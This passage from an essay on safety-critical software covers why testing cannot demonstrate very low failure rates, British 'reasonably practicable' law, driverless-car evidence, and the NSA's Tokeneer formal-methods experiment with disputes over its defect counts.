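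3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³,

or about 3 in a million. That is 3,000 times worse than one in a billion, even with a perfect voting system.

Separately written programs do not fail independently either. Thomas cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so where one team makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version still fails once in 1,000 demands, but a majority vote of three versions now fails about 2.8 times in 10,000, less than four times better than a single version.

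That example is invented, but the measured gain is also modest. Daniels and Tudor report that Les Hatton, using data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, found that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. This could be worth paying for where failure would have severe consequences, but it is far short of a millionfold improvement. And if all the teams work from the same flawed requirements, as they would have at Warsaw, every version can behave in the same dangerous way.

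### The case from experience

Thomas accepted that many safety-critical systems seemed fit for purpose and their accident rates acceptable. He asked whether the targets were stricter than necessary, or whether the conditions that would trigger most faults had not yet occurred.

Daniels and Tudor think the record supports the aviation standard. By their account, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements, over nearly 30 years and in a fleet that had grown to 27,012 commercial jets. They think the weakness lies in the requirements, as at Warsaw and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In the 737 MAX crashes, the software worked as specified when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

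This is good evidence that the industry as a whole does something right. But it comes from service history, the kind of evidence that Daniels and Tudor distrust elsewhere in the same paper. If all 27,012 jets flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take 57 years to reach 4.6 billion hours, and they don't all run the same software. We also can't tell from the record how much DO-178 contributed, compared with experienced engineers, backup systems and pilots. Daniels and Tudor recommend better requirements and more formal methods, a remedy similar to Thomas's. Tudor's company sells tools for formal methods.

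### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others whom their work may endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if the accident rate is already acceptable. The Court of Appeal had already explained the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

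Thomas was a director of the Executive at the time but spoke for himself. He suggested that the Act could oblige the software industry to adopt methods that give strong evidence of safety. The extent of this obligation would depend on the cost of those methods, because a supplier could still argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to a minor risk.

He also preferred the Act's general approach to that of DO-178 and IEC 61508. Whoever creates a hazard should control it and answer for the outcome. If a standard dictates the method, a company can follow every instruction and then say that an accident was not its fault.

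Regulating software by outcomes alone is awkward, however, because by Thomas's arithmetic it may take decades to find out that a system misses its target. He found a way round this in *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report from the United States National Academies. The report would let developers choose their own methods but require them to state exactly which properties they claim, at what level and in what environment. They would support the claim with a *dependability case*, a structured argument that combines tests with analysis and that outsiders can review for no more than about a tenth of what the case cost to write. The report also demanded expertise, since developers who depart from the usual practices need to know why. Thomas knew of only one published standard for safety-critical software that worked this way, the Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic equipment.

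### Driverless cars

Nine months later, in *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?* (Thomas, 2017), he applied the same reasoning to cars. He suggested licensing a new model only when there was 99% confidence that it was at least as safe as an average human driver, on all roads and in all conditions. Britain had about 1.8 deaths per billion miles travelled by car, so a new model would have to drive about 2.6 billion miles without a death to show this by driving alone. Thomas cited the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which had concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

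Thomas expected it would take at least a decade, and maybe far longer, to build a car that could drive itself anywhere (known as Level 5) and to show that it was safe enough. He was certain that commercial pressure would put such cars on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe enough.

These forecasts can now be compared with the record of Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Waymo has found that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The analysis is the company's own, but injury crashes are common enough for a large fleet to provide the data for a comparison. The result is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

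It is weaker evidence about deaths. *Certified Control* (2021) cites RAND's calculation that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the American average of about one per 100 million miles. On the same assumptions, Thomas's 99% confidence would require about 420 million. Sound evidence of safety from before the road tests can reduce the distance, from 275 million miles to 69 million in an example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

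All these totals assume that the software stays the same. Thomas warned that cars would need frequent updates, and that new software could invalidate all the testing done before a model was licensed. Waymo has updated its software repeatedly, so its record spans several versions. Researchers have since looked for ways to keep some of the old evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a method that uses what engineers know about how the failure rate after a change relates to the rate before it. That knowledge is hard to get for software that learns from data. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), carrying evidence over from earlier versions of such software is probably infeasible because nobody can explain well enough how it works.

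The condition about recording failures also matters for a system that monitors the car's driving. The system can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should, and a log may record that it failed but not in which way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use it cautiously.

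Waymo's cars also still have trouble with situations that Thomas named in 2017, when he listed road works and police control of traffic among the things a Level 5 car must handle. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

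But the ban also counts against one of Thomas's assumptions. He wanted proof for all roads and conditions because he thought it impractical to keep driverless cars out of places such as motorway road works. California closed one type of road to them, and a week later they were still carrying passengers on city streets, at more than half a million rides a week. A regulator can therefore ask for evidence about particular roads, which is much easier to collect than evidence about every road.

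### How far off was general AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas, 2017), Thomas had discussed the software that such cars depend on. Machine learning systems adjust themselves to fit large amounts of data, so even their makers may not understand why they behave as they do. He listed open problems from a Royal Society report, including how to verify these systems and how to protect them from attack. He expected machine learning to disrupt work far more than most people thought, and he expected companies to use it long before anyone could show it was safe.

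He was at first less definite about machines that match people's general abilities. He saw no good reason to think them impossible, and cited the AI researcher Alan Bundy's view that machines more intelligent than people were very far in the future. In his final lecture, a year later, Thomas said that AI's successes were all in "tightly constrained areas" and that generally applicable AI seemed "as far in the future as ever". In his lesson G12, he predicted that an AI system would one day do everything a human can, but not in his lifetime.

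The claim about constrained areas no longer holds. A single model can now write software, solve advanced mathematics problems and discuss almost any subject. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks how long a software task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, and it has risen fast.

General AI was therefore much closer in 2018 than Thomas thought. No system has yet met the higher standard in G12, which is the ability to do everything a person can.

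## Tokeneer: an experiment in proving software correct

If testing cannot show that a program will almost never fail, engineers need another kind of evidence. In *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'*, Thomas (2017) argued that they can get it from mathematical proof, and for less than most companies spend on ordinary, buggy software. In a *correct by construction* process, engineers check each step of development against the one before it, using proof where practical, to remove faults as they arise. Thomas called software correct only if it does what its users require and nothing else, keeps working for every possible input, and comes with strong evidence, which outsiders can check, that it meets the first two conditions.

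Thomas traced the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 compared checking a program to checking a long sum. A checker can check each column separately if the carry digits are written down, but otherwise has to check the whole sum as one large task. Turing proposed annotating programs with statements that should be true at particular points, so that a proof about the whole program breaks into small pieces. Software tools can now prove most of those pieces automatically.

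Thomas's main example began in 2002, when suppliers were telling the US National Security Agency (NSA) that it was too difficult and expensive to meet the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at level EAL5 or above. The levels run from EAL1, which requires functional tests, to EAL7, which requires formal verification. The NSA asked Praxis, Thomas's former company, to test the suppliers' claim by rebuilding part of Tokeneer, an experimental system that guarded a secure room of workstations. A visitor presented a smart card and a fingerprint, and the software decided whether to unlock the door.

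### From requirements to code

On the first day, the team separated the core software, which decides who may enter, from the support software that connects it to the card reader, door and other devices. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (2006) that only the core went through the full process. The team worked through successful and failed entries with the NSA, and separately listed the security properties that always had to hold.

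The team then wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation built on set theory and logic, with an English commentary alongside. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) reproduces one of its rules:

enclaveStatus ∉ {notEnrolled, waitingEnrol, waitingEndEnrol} ⇒ ownName ≠ nil

In words, the door station must have a name unless it is still enrolling. The formula has only one meaning, and engineers can check that no operation breaks it. Janet Barnes, who led the Tokeneer team, says in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (2011) that much of the benefit comes before anyone runs a tool, because writing so precisely forces the author to notice gaps in the requirements.

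The team then wrote a formal design, also in Z but closer to a working program. The specification sometimes allowed either of two actions, so the design set priorities, such as logging out an administrator before continuing a visitor's slow entry. The team limited its proofs that the design matched the specification to the harder operations, such as adding entries to the audit log.

The programmers wrote the core in SPARK, the restricted form of Ada. SPARK lets them attach *contracts* that state what each part of the program needs and guarantees. In the version described in AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018), the contract for logging out guarantees that afterwards no administrator is present and no administrator's operation is under way. The tools turn the contracts and the rules of the language into small logical statements called *verification conditions*, and try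 to prove each one. They proved 93% of Tokeneer's conditions automatically, according to Croxford's Praxis slides, *Industrial case study* (2006). The team also proved some, but not all, of the security properties in the code.

Finally, the team tested the program against the formal design and handed it to SPRE, an independent American testing company. SPRE simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks, covering eight kinds of operation, including normal days, power cuts and rare but dangerous cases, such as someone entering at the moment the clocks change.

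### Cost, reliability and three students

The core came to 9,939 lines. Three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the project, a rate of 38 lines per person-day. That rate sounds slow because the 260 days cover everything from requirements to acceptance, as well as work on 3,697 lines of support software that aren't included in the 9,939. Counting those lines too, the rate is 52. The NSA told Praxis that this was the highest productivity it had ever seen.

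The project cost more than the 260 days suggest, however. That figure excludes SPRE's work, and the team spent only 4% of its time on its own system testing, when 25% was more normal at Praxis. Barnes adds that the project had a fixed time limit, so the team left some activities unfinished and estimated what they would have cost. The NSA had previously developed Tokeneer by ordinary methods, but Thomas gave no figures from that project, which would have been the natural comparison.

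SPRE found no failures in the core. It logged two minor failures, both omissions from the user manual, and set others aside as outside the experiment's scope. It concluded with 90% confidence that the system's reliability exceeded 0.9999. Barnes and colleagues do not say whether this figure is per hour, per entry or something else, but it is a modest target, far less strict than aviation's requirement of one failure in a billion hours.

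The NSA wondered whether only experts could work this way, so it gave the software to three students for 12 weeks. None had used Z before, and only one had used SPARK. After 12 to 14 days of training, they adapted the program to real hardware and added a keypad and password, updating the specification, design, code and proofs as they went. Thomas reports that nobody found defects in their work. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Cliff Jones and Thomas, 2020) mentions only two interns. The result is encouraging, but extending a small, unusually well-documented program is easier than starting a new one. Barnes and colleagues warn that many organisations face a steep learning curve.

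### How many defects?

Praxis advertised Tokeneer as "zero defect" software. When the NSA released the whole project to the public in 2008, Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) reported that a survey of the code had found zero defects. But Barnes and colleagues had written that nobody could be sure the core had none, because that would take exhaustive testing, which is impractical. A reader pointed out in Chapman's thread *ANN: Tokeneer material available* (2008) that the project's own web page already listed one defect by the day of the release.

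The number of known errors rose as more people examined the code. AdaCore's *Tokeneer*, an undated page from the company that now develops SPARK, lists four. Barnes counted five in the core by 2011. Two were harmless in the program as it stood, and three were potential security weaknesses. She says that newer tools on their strictest settings would have caught one of the three, and that proving the remaining security properties would have caught another. Engineers could have found the third by checking which parts of the code the tests had exercised. Croxford reported that the tests had covered every statement and branch, but Barnes implies that the team had not measured this.

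Derek Jones, a software analyst and critic of formal methods, gave a much higher figure in *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (2017), a message to a mailing list. He said a 2010 paper by Moy and Wallenburg had found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. Thomas had cited the same paper in his lecture for its praise of Tokeneer, including the remark that "only a few problems can be found several years later".

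Much of the difference probably comes from what each person counted. Barnes counted defects in the core, while Moy and Wallenburg reviewed all the code. Barnes says they found the most significant errors in the support software, which the same engineers had written without formal methods. Neither she nor Derek Jones says how the 20 problems divide between the two parts. If she is right about the most significant errors, they are evidence for formal methods as well as against the slogan, although the two parts did different jobs.

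Diomidis Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, took less than an hour to find problems in the core. The programmers had typed out 17 log file names one by one, though a line or two of code could have generated them. This makes the code harder to change and inflates the number of lines written per day. He also found what he thought was a logic error. The program keeps a flag that should show whether a serious fault has occurred in the audit log. When it deletes an old log file, it combines this flag with the new result using "and", while similar lines use "or". A successful deletion would therefore erase the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion might never be recorded.

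Spinellis hoped someone would prove him wrong about the error. If he was right, a proof that the program never crashes would not have caught it, because neither word would make the program crash. The tools could catch it only if somebody had written a contract specifying how the flag should behave.

A proof can also succeed but establish the wrong property. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* explains that the formal version of the project's first security property did not capture what the team meant, as the team had acknowledged in its documents. The intended property depended on the order of events, so the later researchers also had to prove that the system could follow only certain sequences.

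Newer tools have closed some of the other gaps. In 2018 AdaCore reduced the number of unproved checks in its version of Tokeneer from 234 to 39, and its engineers justified the remaining 39 by hand. They then planted four security weaknesses in the code, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and the tools detected all four.

### Smart cards and air traffic

Tokeneer was tiny by commercial standards, so Thomas also described two larger projects. For one, Praxis built the system that issues security certificates for the MULTOS smart card. The system had about 100,000 lines of code in several languages, including SPARK. In the first year, customers reported three trivial defects and one mistake in the specification, or 0.04 faults per thousand lines.

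The other was iFACTS, which air traffic controllers have used across UK airspace since 2011. It predicts aircraft paths up to fifteen minutes ahead and warns of conflicts. Roderick Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, reported that its 250,000 lines of SPARK produced 152,927 verification conditions, and that the tools proved 98.76% of them automatically. A full run took three hours on a desktop computer, but a run after a small change took about 15 minutes, so developers repeated the proof before committing any change.

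That left 1,901 conditions for people to deal with. Chapman breaks these down in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16* (2015). For 1,701 of them, engineers supplied an extra rule, or *lemma*, and the tools then finished the proof. People reviewed the other 200 themselves. Nobody recorded how long this work took, so the evidence that proof is cheap is incomplete.

These proofs show that iFACTS will not crash from errors such as dividing by zero or overflowing a buffer, but not that it predicts the right path or warns about the right pair of aircraft. Thomas said the team had concentrated on crashes because the system had to be reliable and constantly available. Evidence for his first condition, that software does what its users require, still has to come from the specification, reviews and tests.

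### The 2017 dispute

In October 2017 Thomas defended formal methods on a mailing list for safety engineers. Derek Jones had opened the argument in a message titled *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (2017), objecting that mathematical work contains mistakes like any other. Later that afternoon he added that engineers had built too little software this way to provide reliable data. He said that all he had found about Tokeneer was congratulations from "the usual suspects", and suggested that it had so few known bugs because few people had really used it.

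He was right that the evidence was thin and that much of it came from people connected with Praxis. His point about light use is weaker, because researchers found Tokeneer's defects by analysing the code, which does not require users. The point also does not apply to iFACTS, which is in daily use, though Thomas gave no defect count for it.

Derek Jones then asked whether "correct" just meant correct apart from the bugs nobody had found. Thomas (2017), in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, replied that it meant 100 to 1,000 times fewer defects than typical industrial methods produce. Michael Pont (2017), in the same thread, asked what Thomas was comparing with and what evidence he had. Another engineer, Peter Ladkin, offered two baselines: about 1 error per thousand lines, which counts as world-class for some safety-critical software, and 23 per thousand lines for the Hercules transport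 aircraft.

| Software | Defects counted | Per thousand lines | Compared with the Hercules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULTOS system | 4, reported in the first year | 0.04 | 575 times fewer |
| Tokeneer core | 5, found by 2011 | 0.5 | 46 times fewer |
| All Tokeneer code | 20, as Derek Jones counted them | 1.5 | 16 times fewer |

Only MULTOS supports Thomas's claim, and only against the weaker baseline. MULTOS is 25 times better than the world-class figure, and the Tokeneer core is only twice as good. The MULTOS count is also flattering, since it includes only faults that customers reported in one year. The Tokeneer core is a fairer match for the Hercules, because analysts searched both for faults. An improvement of around fifty times would still be very valuable, but it is less than Thomas promised.

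Pont also thought that enthusiasts for formal methods should spend more time with the small teams, short of time and money, that build many safety-related systems. Thomas replied the next day that Praxis had only 40 people when it began using such methods. He accepted that there were real barriers, since most systems contain old components, nobody has a formal specification of how people behave, and training is slow and expensive.

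Thomas thought cyberattacks had made the change necessary anyway. Safety engineers often assume that separate components fail independently, and that a rare fault in one car won't affect a whole fleet of ten thousand at once. But an attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it in every car on the same day. Criminals without much skill can do this with stolen tools, such as the one developed by the NSA that the WannaCry ransomware used. This is a strong argument against relying on tests of random failures, but it doesn't solve the problem of how a small team would pay for the alternative. He suggested introducing the methods gradually, one component at a time.

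Derek Jones kept pointing out that proof covers only part of what a program does. In his last reply, Thomas said that everyone else was discussing how to reduce the errors under their control as far as reasonably practical. That is close to the test in British safety law, which does not demand perfection either.

### Why the methods stayed rare

Tokeneer succeeded on the NSA's terms, but it led to no sales of the SPARK tools and no further NSA projects. Thomas and Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, tried to explain such disappointments in their 2020 history. Market incentives favour quick, cheap software, but Jones and Thomas found that people and management also mattered a great deal.

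IBM's laboratory at Hursley in Hampshire worked with Oxford University until 1993 to specify its CICS transaction system in Z. The project found more problems early and had fewer overall, and it won a Queen's Award. By 2011 little trace of Z remained at Hursley. Some supporters had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers chose the methods for later versions. One fairly senior manager, on hearing that Z was just mathematical notation, had replied, "I hate mathematics". Careful specification also takes months before it produces any code, which worries managers who measure progress by lines written.

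Proving software correct is far more expensive after it has been written. An American company had already written the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor when the regulator wanted it formally verified. The verification took four years and cost £7 million, or about £70 for each of the software's roughly 100,000 lines, and the team grew to more than 80 people. Much of the cost came from translating the existing specifications into mathematics by hand.

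Some customers had reasons to avoid the better evidence that formal proofs provide. At a meeting before Britain's air traffic service ordered iFACTS, Thomas heard someone object that if the service gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always expect them. Large European companies also repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory at the highest level of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard.

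Cliff Jones and Thomas were more hopeful about recent work at Facebook and Amazon, where more engineers know the basic theory and the tools fit into their normal routine. They also acknowledged a less favourable study of CDIS, an earlier Praxis air traffic system. Two academics examined its code and records and concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code.

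### Proofs written by AI

AI may remove one of these obstacles, the shortage of people who can write proofs. AI models can now write proofs that a separate program checks, so users do not have to trust the model's reasoning.

Such a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. An AI-written proof that a program cannot crash, like the iFACTS proofs, does not show that the program gives the right answers.

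Even so, cheap proofs would largely answer Pont, because a small team could obtain them without hiring specialists. Proving things about finished code might also cost much less than it did at Sizewell. AI helps less with deciding what to prove, which is where Cliff Jones and Thomas see the greatest benefit of formal methods. Writing a formal specification during its bid for CDIS left Praxis with more than 100 questions for the customer. An AI system could help draft such questions, but the customer would still have to answer them.

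### Backing the claim with a guarantee

Most buyers cannot judge a proof or a specification in Z. In the mailing-list dispute, Thomas gave them a simpler test. He said they should believe a strong claim if the developer backs it with a guarantee, and treat any other claim that software is fit for its purpose as "marketing puff". He wanted developers to offer such guarantees instead of the long licence agreements in which they try to disclaim all liability.

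Praxis gave a one-year warranty on the MULTOS system and a longer one on CDIS. In an interview, Thomas remembered the CDIS warranty as lasting ten years, but he and Cliff Jones put it at five. Praxis could afford to offer a warranty because a formal specification let both sides tell a fault from a change in what the customer wanted. The warranty lapsed if the customer altered the software or hired another company to add features.

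This kind of warranty gives the developer a financial reason to find faults before delivery. But it promises repairs, not compensation for an accident, and it covers only departures from the agreed specification. It would not have covered the braking logic at Warsaw, which worked as its designers had specified.
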